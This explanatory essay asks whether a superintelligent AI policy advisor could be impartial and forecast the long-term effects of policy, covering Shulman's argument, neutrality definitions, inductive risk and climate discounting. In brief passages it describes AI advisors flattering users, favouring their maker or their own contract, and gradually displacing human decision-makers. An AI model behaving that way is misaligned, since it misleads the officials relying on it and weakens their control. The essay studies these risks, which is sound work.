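# Could a superintelligent policy advisor be impartial and foresee the long-term effects of policy?

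## What an AI policy advisor would be, and the case for having one

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that answers a government's questions and recommends policies but has no authority to carry them out. Ministers and officials would ask it the questions they now ask economists, civil servants and think tanks, such as whether to tax carbon, when to close schools in an epidemic, or how high to build a sea wall. The proposal is for an advisor far more capable than any of those people. Its supporters hope it could judge policies without favouring any party or interest, and foresee effects that human experts miss. Nobody has built one, so any claim about its abilities is an inference, based partly on how present AI systems have performed and partly on argument.

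The closest things to an AI policy advisor today are language models, of which ChatGPT is the best known. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Government offices use them, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes millions of people turning to them as companions, thought partners and guides. The paper also cites early research suggesting that the models affect political beliefs.

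None of these is a superintelligence, which usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the discussion, began with a looser definition: minds that greatly outperform the best humans across many general domains. Wilks (2019) explained in a lecture at Gresham College that the word "many" is necessary because machines have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess, and nobody considers a calculator intelligent. Breadth matters a great deal for policy. A carbon tax involves the habits of drivers, the engineering of power grids and the finance minister's chances at the next election, and an advisor brilliant at only one of these could still give poor advice overall.

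Capability also doesn't guarantee that an AI system will serve its users well. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims its designers or users intend, and a very capable system can still be badly aligned. One familiar fault is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which has long been a weakness of rulers' human advisers too.

### Answering, obeying and ruling

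*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, summarizes three types of powerful AI system that he describes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-term. If asked how to cut a country's emissions by a fifth, an oracle would only describe one or more possible taxes. A genie given the same request would start changing the tax code. A sovereign might already have concluded, without being asked, that emissions ought to fall.

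The AI advisor is an oracle, or question-answering system, that also recommends policies. People who favour limiting AI to this role usually do so for safety. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives helping a politician choose a climate policy as one use of a question-answering system, and notes that such systems do not affect the world directly or make long-term plans. The "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is a similar design. It consists of a world model, which generates causal theories to explain what happens, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Its designers intend it to have no goals of its own.

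How much safety this provides is disputed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the reading-group guide, objected that a machine cannot simply "answer questions" without goals, because it has to decide what to find out, how to think about it, and which of countless possible answers to give. Bostrom himself thought his types were not sharply distinct, since each could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle that works exactly as intended can still be used by someone with bad aims, and if a minister approves everything it recommends, it is arguably a sovereign in practice.

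Some writers want AI to do more than advise. An essay from the research group Forethought argues for handing decisions over to AI systems because they will eventually decide much better than people do on a range of important subjects. But Rost (2026) assessed the prospect of a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six conditions drawn from political theory and AI research, including legitimacy, accountability and corrigibility (roughly, whether people can still correct the system), and found structural failures on four. An AI advisor avoids becoming such an authority only while officials can refuse its advice.

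### What goes into a recommendation

The recommendation "Adopt this carbon tax" combines at least five claims. Some are factual, which evidence could in principle settle. Others are value judgments about what is good, fair or worth a sacrifice, which facts alone do not settle.

| Part | For the carbon tax | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the tax is for: lower emissions, revenue, cleaner air | Value judgment |
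| Options | This tax, a higher one, a permit scheme, subsidies, or nothing | Mixed |
| Causal forecast | What changes because of the tax | Factual |
| Uncertainty | How far off the forecast may be | Factual |
| Weighing | Whether the gains are worth the losses, and who bears them | Value judgment |

A causal forecast is an estimate of how an outcome would differ if a government adopted a policy rather than not, all else equal. It is easy to get wrong, even with perfect data on what happened. Suppose a country emits 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and is considering a carbon tax. In ten years, it would emit 100 million tonnes a year without the tax, because its old coal plants are closing anyway, and 80 million with it. If the country adopts the tax, its annual emissions will fall by 40 million tonnes, but the tax will have caused only 20 million of that fall. Nobody can then observe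 what emissions would have been without the tax, so the 100 million is always an estimate.

The uncertainty is also a factual matter. Suppose the advisor gives a 90% chance that the true cut lies between 5 and 35 million tonnes. A single outcome cannot prove that range right or wrong, but over a few hundred such forecasts, one can count how often the true value fell inside the range. If the advisor's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, it is overconfident.

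No amount of data can settle how to weigh the tax's harms against its benefits. The tax raises the heating bill of a pensioner in a cold village and prevents some flood damage to people alive in 2080, many of them in other countries. Two ministers could agree on every figure in the forecast and vote opposite ways without either being mistaken.

The list of options depends partly on facts, since the law and the available technology rule some out, but somebody also chooses which of the rest to consider. A tax that is better than doing nothing may be worse than a permit scheme nobody considered. Similar choices affect the forecasts. An advisor that forecasts emissions and growth but not what happens to coal towns has treated the towns as less important, even if every forecast is perfect. How sure a government should be before it acts also depends on which kind of error it would rather risk.

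### Shulman's argument

The most detailed case for such advisors comes from a 2024 interview that Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his concrete scenarios of superhuman AI, gave to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Most of his argument concerns the factual questions behind a recommendation that people now treat as matters of opinion, such as what foreign leaders intend, what a legal manoeuvre would lead to, and how a reform would affect the next election. The argument rests on four premises.

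1. Some people judge social and political questions better than others, so there is a skill to acquire.
2. Developers can train AI systems for predictive accuracy, and can take them well past the best humans at it.
3. Rival parties can verify the advice for themselves, and will converge on it.
4. Leaders have reasons of their own to heed it.

If all four hold, governments would have unbiased best estimates at each step of making a policy. Shulman thinks many policy failures, traced back step by step, would then shrink drastically.

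He argues that judging social questions is a skill, because some people forecast them reliably better than others, which wouldn't happen if the answers were pure guesswork. He also points out that people understand disease and the economy better than they did two hundred years ago, and that AI would multiply the effort that goes into such understanding by many orders of magnitude. He thinks the main difficulty is that politicians and voters cannot easily tell who has good judgment.

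Shulman also doesn't need the answers to be certain. Suppose the most reasonable view on some disputed question is a 70 per cent probability. People with an interest in one answer talk and act as though it were 100, and their opponents as though it were 0. An advisor that reliably gave 70 would let a government act on the right odds, even if the dispute remained unsettled. Shulman expects the largest relative gains from AI in these subjects, larger than in chemistry, where existing methods already work well.

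Shulman describes training a language model to forecast events that happened after its training text was written. For example, developers can ask a model that learned only from text written up to 2021 to forecast the events of 2022. They let it reason at length, search old documents and write code to model the problem, then adjust it so that the procedures that gave accurate forecasts become more likely. In 2024 he judged the early attempts "not very good". He also named a limit that more computing power does not obviously remove. Forecasts about the careers of a million workers are largely independent, so they supply close to a million lessons. Forecasts about economies are much less independent, because the world has had only one history. A model corrected on whether a recession came in 2008 has in effect seen the answers to later questions about unemployment and health in those years.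 Shulman is sure that superintelligent forecasters would beat today's macroeconomists by a lot, but he said they would still do much worse than if they could study billions of planets with different economies.

He calls verification "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". He hopes that left and right, or any two rivals, could each train or audit their own AI for accuracy and find that the answers agree, much as scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs. He acknowledges that this is far harder while one company or country has a long lead, because the others lack the means to check its system and the leader may not want to hand it over.

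Shulman thinks even self-interested leaders would have reasons to use an AI advisor. They want policies that work or at least prove popular, and they can use advisors that their own allies have built or inspected. They can also cite the advice to defend unpopular decisions. Once the public can consult the same system, which he calls "HonestGPT", a politician who ignores what everyone knows to be the best estimate looks much worse when things go wrong. He thinks that even 5 per cent of voters would have an enormous effect if they took such assessments seriously and switched sides because of them.

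Shulman observes that moral disputes often involve false factual claims. For example, opponents of admitting women to a profession used to argue that women did not want to enter it, but if that had been true, there would have been no need to forbid it. He expects that better judgment about facts and logic would continue to shift moral opinion, as it has in the past, and would change every present ideology to some extent.

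### The COVID-19 example

Shulman applied his argument to the pandemic, from the years before it to the vaccination campaigns. The example is a thought experiment, made with hindsight.

He begins with preparation. Specialists knew that pandemics recur and, after SARS and MERS, that coronaviruses were a likely source of the next one. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion, and argues that spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention, or even $100 billion, would have been worth it. If, for illustration, a pandemic of that size has a one in a hundred chance of starting in any given year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. Whether it is worth spending that much on prevention depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. An advisor that both sides trusted could have forecast that effect, and the sensors and surveillance networks the money would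 have paid for might have identified the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

Local officials in Wuhan may have had reason to play the outbreak down, since a panic could hurt their careers. In Shulman's scenario, the national leadership would have AI systems that read the newspapers and the muddled local data and estimate the chance of a disaster costing trillions and damaging the party. Local officials would also have AI advisors, which would recommend what makes sense for the country as a whole. Officials who followed that advice would be protected from blame, so they would have less incentive to stay quiet.

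With early warning, governments might still have contained the virus, as they had contained SARS, by stopping outbound flights and tracing contacts. At this stage, the advisor would judge whether a given tracing system was adequate and, if not, what it lacked. Shulman dwells on how the Centers for Disease Control, the US federal public-health agency, botched its own test while preventing others from testing, so that the country missed much of the virus's spread. A trustworthy forecast of the consequences, including the effect on his chances of re-election, would have given the president a strong reason to overrule the agency.

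He discusses vaccines at greatest length. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked, was large by historical standards, but he thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. European governments haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He thinks governments were cautious because politicians look foolish if they buy a useless vaccine but can seldom be held to account for the deaths if they buy too little of a good one. Public advice from a source with a known record would change that. The advisor would also have pressed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. He thinks these trials could have brought distribution forward by months. The advisor would have listed in advance what would delay them,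 from disputes over preparing a suitable strain of the virus to regulators taking the weekend off when they could have decided three days sooner.

He extends the story to school closures and vaccine resistance. In the vaccine case, he imagines Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company, explaining to sceptical conservatives that refusing vaccines was killing conservatives disproportionately, which they might believe if it came from Grok.

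In much of this, the AI provides forecasts to serve a goal the politician has chosen. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and Shulman thinks a fast vaccine was also the better policy, so advice on winning votes was much the same as advice on saving lives.

### Doubts from the same interview

Wiblin asked what happens when good policy and political advantage conflict, since politics is about power as well as understanding. Democrats had grown wary of a rushed vaccine while they were running against Trump, and he asked whether they would have had their own advisors tell them how to slow it down. Shulman answered that most of the public and most activists would find such deliberate sabotage horrible, that it helps a party only when voters blame the wrong people, and that voters with good advisors of their own would be harder to fool.

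In a pure contest, advice open to everyone may help nobody. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small game in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure. A player who alone picks the right place takes it all; otherwise they split it. With no information, each can expect half. If an oracle informs only one player, that player's expectation rises to three quarters. If its advice is public, both go to the right place and each is back to half. In other games in the paper, revealing only part of the truth does help one side. The paper studies pure contests because help and harm have exact definitions there. It does not claim that most of life is like that, and a vaccine, for example, protects the voters of both parties.

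Wiblin also suggested that some social questions may be unanswerable, however intelligent the advisor, without experiments it has no means to run. Shulman repeated his argument that people already differ in their skill at answering such questions, so progress is possible. This leaves open how far the progress can go. Another objection is that people believe all sorts of nonsense and would distrust even a system with an excellent record. Shulman replied that leaders need not persuade everybody. A president who trusts his own advisor can act on its advice, and with abundant AI labour he would no longer lack competent people to carry out his orders.

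Shulman himself raised two of the hardest doubts. The first is that an AI might favour the company that built it. If officials ask ChatGPT how to regulate Google or OpenAI, and it recommends a rule very favourable to OpenAI, they have reason to wonder whether they can trust the answer. The second is that people may want biased answers. Few would buy a service openly advertised as propaganda, but many prefer news slanted towards their side, and some will ask an AI to protect their faith or their politics from contrary evidence. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better.

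### Two other versions of the idea

Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* applies the same hope on a larger scale, to the intelligence explosion, a possible runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. Goldhaber sets three conditions: people must trust their AI advisors, the advisors must deserve that trust by using reliable methods of finding out what is true, and those methods must be common enough that different advisors and their users can rely on one another's reasoning. He argues that under these conditions the advisors would warn against an uncontrolled explosion if and only if it was really dangerous, and humanity could coordinate on the warning.

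Goldhaber sketches two ways this might go. Billions of people, each with a trusted advisor, might reach the same conclusion and know that the others had too, so that a supermajority formed quickly. Or governments locked in a race might all receive sound strategic advice, see that sabotage and haste would leave everyone worse off, and settle on an agreement they could verify. Unlike Shulman, Goldhaber has in mind systems that are wise but not superhuman. He insists that nobody should build an advisor to push a chosen policy, including his own, because people would immediately stop trusting it. He also gives many reasons for doubt. Advisors may flatter, carry their makers' bias or slowly displace human decision-makers, rival groups will all call their systems truthful, and wise systems may take longer to build than clever ones. He assumes the advice will be good but doubts that anyone could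 confirm it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts the same bottleneck, arguing that building useful systems will eventually be easy compared with getting people to trust the right ones in fields where the truth is hard to check.

*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, proposes that AI monitor leaders as well as advise them. The essay suggests standards that no human organisation could meet, such as a "99.99" reliability rate of not taking bribes or telling lies, but doesn't specify whether the figure counts people, decisions or years. A government could require AI companies to meet such standards before they build anything more powerful, which would give the companies a motive to invent the necessary tools. Limited AI systems might also make it easier to oversee the overseers, because testers can examine a machine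 far more thoroughly than ministers would let anyone examine them.

The essay considers three objections: that using AI at high levels of government makes a loss of control more likely, that it makes government too complicated to understand, and that people will trust it too much. It answers each by arguing, roughly, that careful, gradual adoption keeps the risk below the benefit. A commenter raised a fourth objection, that leaders today depend on thousands of civil servants to inform them and carry out their orders, and that this dependence may help keep them accountable. The author replied that he wanted to augment those institutions rather than dismantle them, and that in the world he would prefer, more people might work in government than do now.

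## What it would mean for policy advice to be impartial

A finance minister who asks for impartial advice on a carbon tax could want any of four things. She might want an advisor with nothing to gain from the answer, or one that treats her party and the opposition alike. She might want everyone's interests to count equally, including those of people not yet born. Or she might only want an advisor that follows the evidence on questions of fact, regardless of who it embarrasses. An advisor can meet one of these standards and fail the others, and in some cases two of them are incompatible.

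### A hard case for each standard

Courts expect judges to have no stake in the outcome, so a judge doesn't hear a case about a company whose shares she owns. An AI advisor has an obvious conflict of interest on questions about its maker, such as the one about regulating OpenAI that worried Shulman. The conflict is worse when the question is whether the government should renew the advisor's own contract. Asking a rival system doesn't help, because its maker gains if the contract isn't renewed.

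An advisor with no stake in a policy could still give slanted advice. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that language models pick up values from their training and from their makers' design decisions. Users who treat the output as neutral information may adopt those values without noticing.

An impartial advisor should apply the same test to each party's claims. Suppose the government claims that a neighbouring country's carbon tax cut emissions, the opposition claims that emissions rose, and reliable records show a fall. An advisor that gives both claims the same space and the same respectful tone misleads the minister, while one that applies the same test to both will correct only the opposition. If one party makes more false claims than the other, this test will produce more corrections of that party, so the number of corrections alone cannot show whether an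 advisor is fair or biased.

Giving equal weight to everyone's interests becomes controversial when "everyone" includes foreigners. For example, suppose a billion dollars could protect either 10,000 people at home with a sea wall or 200,000 people in a poorer country's river delta. An advisor that counted them all equally would recommend protecting the delta, and most governments would stop consulting it. If it counted only citizens, it would be siding with parties that put the nation first against those that don't. The same difficulty arises with future people, who can't object to being left out.

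The last standard, that only evidence should shape factual claims, is hardest to meet when the evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise it looks like the easiest standard to meet, because whether the tax reduced emissions doesn't depend on who wants that to be true. But a regulator has to decide whether a chemical is safe before anyone is certain, and how much evidence is enough seems to depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s, and their debate bears directly on whether an AI could base its factual claims only on evidence.

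### Political neutrality by degrees

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. Part of their case is philosophical. The ideal of neutrality already involves endorsing particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Moving to the political centre doesn't help, because the centre is itself a position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is stronger. They also argue that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, whether they judged it by its consequences, which are uncertain, or by its intent, which nobody can observe.

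Their other arguments are technical. The text that models learn from is biased, and so are the people who rate the models' answers during training. A model's answers to the same question also vary, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a minister a biased answer to an important question.

These arguments are strongest against neutrality of effect, since almost any true statement about a carbon tax helps one party. They are weaker against the idea of applying the same standards of evidence to both parties. Fisher and colleagues allow that some narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

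| Approximation | What the system does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Withholds useful information, such as what a minority's rights are |
| Avoidance | Offers a related fact instead of an answer | The choice of fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Answers, and labels the answer's slant | A labelled slant can still persuade |
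| Uniform neutrality | Gives everyone the same answer | The answer may be equally biased for everyone |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own politics | Reinforces what the user already believes |
| System transparency | Comes with a published account of its biases | Users who know of a bias may still absorb it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Competes with systems of other slants | Users face contradictory answers |

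Several of these approaches would suit a chatbot better than a government's advisor. A minister who asks whether to close the schools can't use a refusal, and mirroring her politics would be close to sycophancy. Reasonable pluralism and the two kinds of transparency are more promising. But pluralism can lapse into what Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", which gives weak claims the same standing as strong ones. They also note that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so balance would sometimes mean including worse information. Their own selection scheme has trouble with some questions, including "Is climate change caused by human activity?"

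Their test of AI models from 2024 and early 2025 shows how hard it is even to define neutral behaviour. The researchers turned articles of the UN's declaration of human rights into questions and decided that a model should answer them directly, without offering a range of views. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions and avoided another 16.7%. The researchers judged it too cautious, but a government that rejects parts of the declaration would have praised the same answers as neutral.

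*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a rival definition, "maximum equal approval", which leaves the decision to the disputants. Under this rule, the best answer on a controversial subject is one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. If one draft satisfies 80% of the left and 50% of the right, and another satisfies 60% of each, the second is better. The rule's great merit is that anyone can measure approval with a survey, but it can also reward vagueness. A draft that plainly states that the neighbour's emissions fell might lose most of the opposition's supporters, while a vaguer draft would keep them. Because people judge only whether an answer includes their perspective fairly, they could in principle approve of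 one that says they are wrong, but how many would do so is an empirical question.

### The ideal observer

Philosophers have also tried to define the impartial judge directly. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal person. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison objected that nobody fits this description.

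In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) accept that no human is perfectly impartial and suggest that software might come closer. Most of their examples are personal choices, such as finding a restaurant that meets the user's views on animal welfare, but they also consider epidemics. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness, did not. An artificial moral advisor could gather the infection figures, estimate the spread under each policy, and recommend the most effective policy that respected privacy and liberty as far as possible. It would apply the same principles to familiar diseases as to frightening ones.

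Firth gave his observer every non-ethical fact because choosing only the morally relevant ones would have assumed an answer to what morality is. Real software can't gather every fact, so it needs a criterion of relevance, which Giubilini and Savulescu's design takes from the user. Its policy advice then has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do x". The system could also rank the other options by how well they fit those principles.

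They accept that advisors with different users would gather different facts. During a quarantine, one minister's advisor might count deaths while another's counts days of confinement. Both advisors could report only truths, and the ministers would still understand the same epidemic differently.

The artificial moral advisor would favour nobody unless its user told it to. A minister could instruct it to favour his own region, and its creators say only that this use would conflict with morality as many people define it. To prevent the worst uses, they would have a panel of moral experts install filters, for example against advising anyone to kill or steal. They concede that killing is occasionally justified and that the software would be unreliable in such cases, but they consider these cases rare. They are rare in everyday personal decisions, but a defence ministry deals with them regularly.

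A government also has no single set of principles to enter into an advisor. Coalition partners disagree, and an election can replace one set with another. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the criticism that artificial moral advisors assume stable principles, when people's values keep changing with experience and circumstance. Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this by letting users revise their principles when the advice seems wrong to them. Software can't settle who would be entitled to revise a state's principles, because that is a question about democratic authority.

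### How much evidence is enough

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that scientists can't supply the facts and leave all the value judgments to others. The argument would also apply to an AI that tried to give a government only the facts. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical matter. For example, we would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

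Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should state the probability of a hypothesis and let other people act on it.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the batch is clean. A vet who thinks infecting a monkey would be 50 times as bad as protecting it would be good should use the batch, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 50. A doctor who puts the ratio for a child at 1,000 should refuse it. Both can use the 99% figure, whereas a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would lead one of them to the wrong decision. Shulman's hope that an advisor would say 70% where partisans say 100% or 0% applies the same idea to politics.

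Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% still accepts a hypothesis, that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey responded that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these might be fatal. The objection also matters in practice, because a forecaster could always spend another month refining an estimate, and whether to do so depends partly on the consequences of being wrong.

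Jeffrey also conceded that real science doesn't follow his approach, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to each. An AI advisor might do better, because software can attach a probability to every claim in a long report, though those probabilities would still have to be accurate.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes a more damaging objection. Before anyone calculates a probability, scientists have made many smaller decisions that carry a risk of error, and the politicians who receive the result never hear of them. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. To find out whether a dioxin causes cancer, toxicologists give it to rats and compare them with undosed rats, some of which will develop tumours anyway. They therefore have to choose how large a difference counts as an effect. A strict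 threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. False alarms make industry pay for needless regulation, while missed harms lead to more cancer among the public. Larger experiments would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Researchers also use judgment when they read the evidence. In 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dioxin-fed rats that became central to American regulation. Three sets of experts examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. They were Kociba's team, a pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists working for the paper industry in 1990. The seven also disagreed among themselves and settled the disputed slides by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its rules.

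Hiding which rats received which dose would normally guard against bias, but high doses visibly damage the liver, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them. Douglas concludes that someone who has to classify a borderline slide, and can foresee the consequences of each kind of mistake, should take them into account.

On her account, values only help to decide which mistake to risk where the evidence is ambiguous. They are never a reason to believe something, so wanting dioxins to be harmless is no evidence that they are. The standard of "evidence alone" therefore survives in a weaker form, in which values may affect how much evidence an advisor demands but not what it takes the evidence to show.

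A defender of Jeffrey could apply his answer to individual observations and ask the pathologists for a probability on every slide. Humans would find this exhausting, but a sufficiently capable AI could do it for every ambiguous observation in every study, then show how the final estimate changes under strict and lenient readings. That would expose a large share of the judgments Douglas worries about. It wouldn't expose the choice of categories (pathologists replaced their scheme for classifying rat-liver abnormalities in the 1980s) or the decision about which studies to include.

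### What damage a century away is worth today

In one example from climate economics, two or three numbers largely determine the conclusion. A policy that prevents damage in a hundred years costs money now, so economists compare the two sums using a discount rate, which works like an interest rate in reverse. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains that at 3%, £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. Over a century, small differences in the rate have enormous effects. With continuous discounting, a future sum is multiplied by e^(−rt) to get its present value, where r is the rate and t the number of years. A trillion dollars of damage in 100 years is then worth about $247 billion today at 1.4%, and about $4 billion at 5.5%.

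At the lower rate, a government should be willing to pay up to sixty times as much to prevent that damage as at the higher rate. The lower rate is the one preferred in the Stern Review, the 2006 report on climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government, which called for urgent and deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, found that the Review's recommendations depended decisively on a near-zero social discount rate. The higher rate, 5.5%, corresponds to the values commonly given for Nordhaus's own models.

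Both rates come from a formula known as the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg:

- r is the discount rate on future consumption.
- δ (delta) is the rate at which the well-being of future people counts for less merely because it comes later. It often includes a small allowance for the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy it.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
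- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.

Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1, and expected growth of 1.3%, which gives 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. The usual figures for Nordhaus are 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which give 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%. Growth is a factual matter, though a very uncertain one. Dasgupta (2006) identifies δ and η as the ethical values in the calculation. One is about how to trade the well-being of future generations against our own given that they come later, and the other is about how to trade well-being between people whenever they live. (The allowance for extinction inside δ is factual.)

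Mixing the two economists' figures shows how much of the disagreement is ethical.

| δ and η | Growth (g) | Discount rate (r) | $1 trillion in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 billion |
| Stern's | 2% | 2.1% | $122 billion |
| Nordhaus's | 1.3% | 4.1% | $17 billion |
| Nordhaus's | 2% | 5.5% | $4 billion |

If we start with Stern's figures and raise only the growth rate, the value of preventing the damage halves. If we instead keep his growth rate and use Nordhaus's δ and η, the value falls to about a fifteenth. So even an AI that could forecast the next century's growth perfectly would leave most of the gap between the two valuations.

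Giving everyone's interests equal weight doesn't determine the discount rate either. It suggests a δ near zero, since a person's date of birth seems no better a reason for discounting her welfare than her place of birth. But it doesn't determine η. With δ at 0.1% and growth at 1.3%, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the present value from $247 billion to $67 billion.

A high η expresses concern for the poor, and if growth continues, the poor in this comparison are the people alive now. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* therefore suggests that admirers of John Rawls, the philosopher who gave priority to the worst-off, should probably favour a high discount rate.

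The same page quotes Nordhaus's best-known objection to Stern's rate. If scientists discovered a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards, then by the Review's method it would be worth paying about $7 trillion today, or 15% of the world's annual consumption, to remove it. The sum is so large because the damage grows with the economy almost as fast as discounting shrinks it, so tiny losses add up over centuries. Nordhaus thinks this is absurd. Someone who believes that people in 2300 matter as much as we do could accept the result or raise η.

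Nordhaus would instead choose δ and η so that the discount rate matches today's market returns. This is attractive because economists can observe those returns, rather than having to make a philosophical choice. But market returns reflect how living people trade off their own present and future, and using them to decide what we owe people in 2126 is itself an ethical choice. An AI advisor that used the market rate without comment would have made that choice for the minister.

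### A menu instead of a recommendation

The obvious remedy is to give the minister several answers and state the assumptions behind each. For example, the advisor could give one spending limit for a minister who thinks that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs and that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and another for a minister who would rather follow market returns. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. uses the term "honest broker" for an expert who lays out the available policies instead of campaigning for one of them. Giubilini and Savulescu's ranked list of options is much like this. If the advisor offered several answers, it wouldn't need values of its own, and two parties that disagreed could use the same document.

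Someone still has to choose which combinations of assumptions to present. Four disputed assumptions with five possible values each make 625 combinations, more than any minister will read. Whoever cuts them to six decides which disagreements deserve consideration, which is also the problem with reasonable pluralism. The choice of what to measure matters as much, as with the carbon-tax forecast that left out the coal towns.

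Wording can also make advice less impartial. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies only that the current share is 30%. The reply is accurate and recommends nothing, but it may leave the impression that 30% is about right.

This objection shows that a menu can't be free of value judgments, but a menu may still be better than a bare recommendation. It works well in the discounting case, because economists know which numbers they disagree about and anyone can substitute their own. It works much less well when people disagree about what the question is, as when one party sees a coal town's closure as a cost to compensate and another sees it as a wrong that no payment could put right. The advisor can write new rows with less effort than a human expert. If the opposition, the coal towns and a foreign government could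 each add options and measures and have the same system fill them in, no single office would control the choice of rows.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) warns of "value laundering", in which officials pass a political choice through an opaque AI system to make it look like a technical result. They can then blame the AI for the decision. For example, a ministry that wanted to do little about the climate could adopt an advisor that uses a 5.5% discount rate, then announce that the AI had found sea walls to be poor value.

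Caputo's main safeguard is to make agencies state in the official record how they set any parameter that involves values. His examples include the weight given to different factors and the error rates an agency will tolerate, the issue Rudner raised with the drug and the belt buckles. Rudner had similarly concluded that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgments they make.

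The safeguard depends on the agency knowing which judgments it has made. The agency can record that it chose a discount rate of 2%, but it can't record how its software learned to treat borderline cases if nobody there knows that those cases could have been treated differently.

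## Where bias in AI advice comes from and how it is measured

An AI advisor's answers reflect judgments that other people made before an agency bought it. The developer chose the text the model learned from, hired people to rate its answers, and wrote instructions for how it should behave. The model may also have picked up preferences that nobody intended. How a minister words a question can affect the answer too, and the government can demand changes to the model as a condition of the contract. A test that detects one of these six influences will often miss the others.

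### Training text and human raters

Language models can absorb opinions from their training text along with facts. Researchers can test whether a particular kind of text has this effect by training copies of one model on texts that differ in a single respect and comparing the results.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes such an experiment on long-term ethics. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 very short stories. In each story, one character argued for putting either future generations or people alive today first. The character also owned something from a university, such as an old Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup. In one set, the characters from elite universities defended future generations and the others defended present people. Another set reversed this, and a control set assigned the universities at random.

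The researchers then asked the models open questions about moral priorities. The original GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers 25% of the time, and the control stories barely changed that. The figure rose to 55% when the elite characters had defended future generations and fell to 21% when they had defended present people. In other experiments, the researchers found that models take on more traits from characters who resemble a helpful AI assistant. They suspect that GPT-4.1 represents its assistant as similar to people from elite universities.

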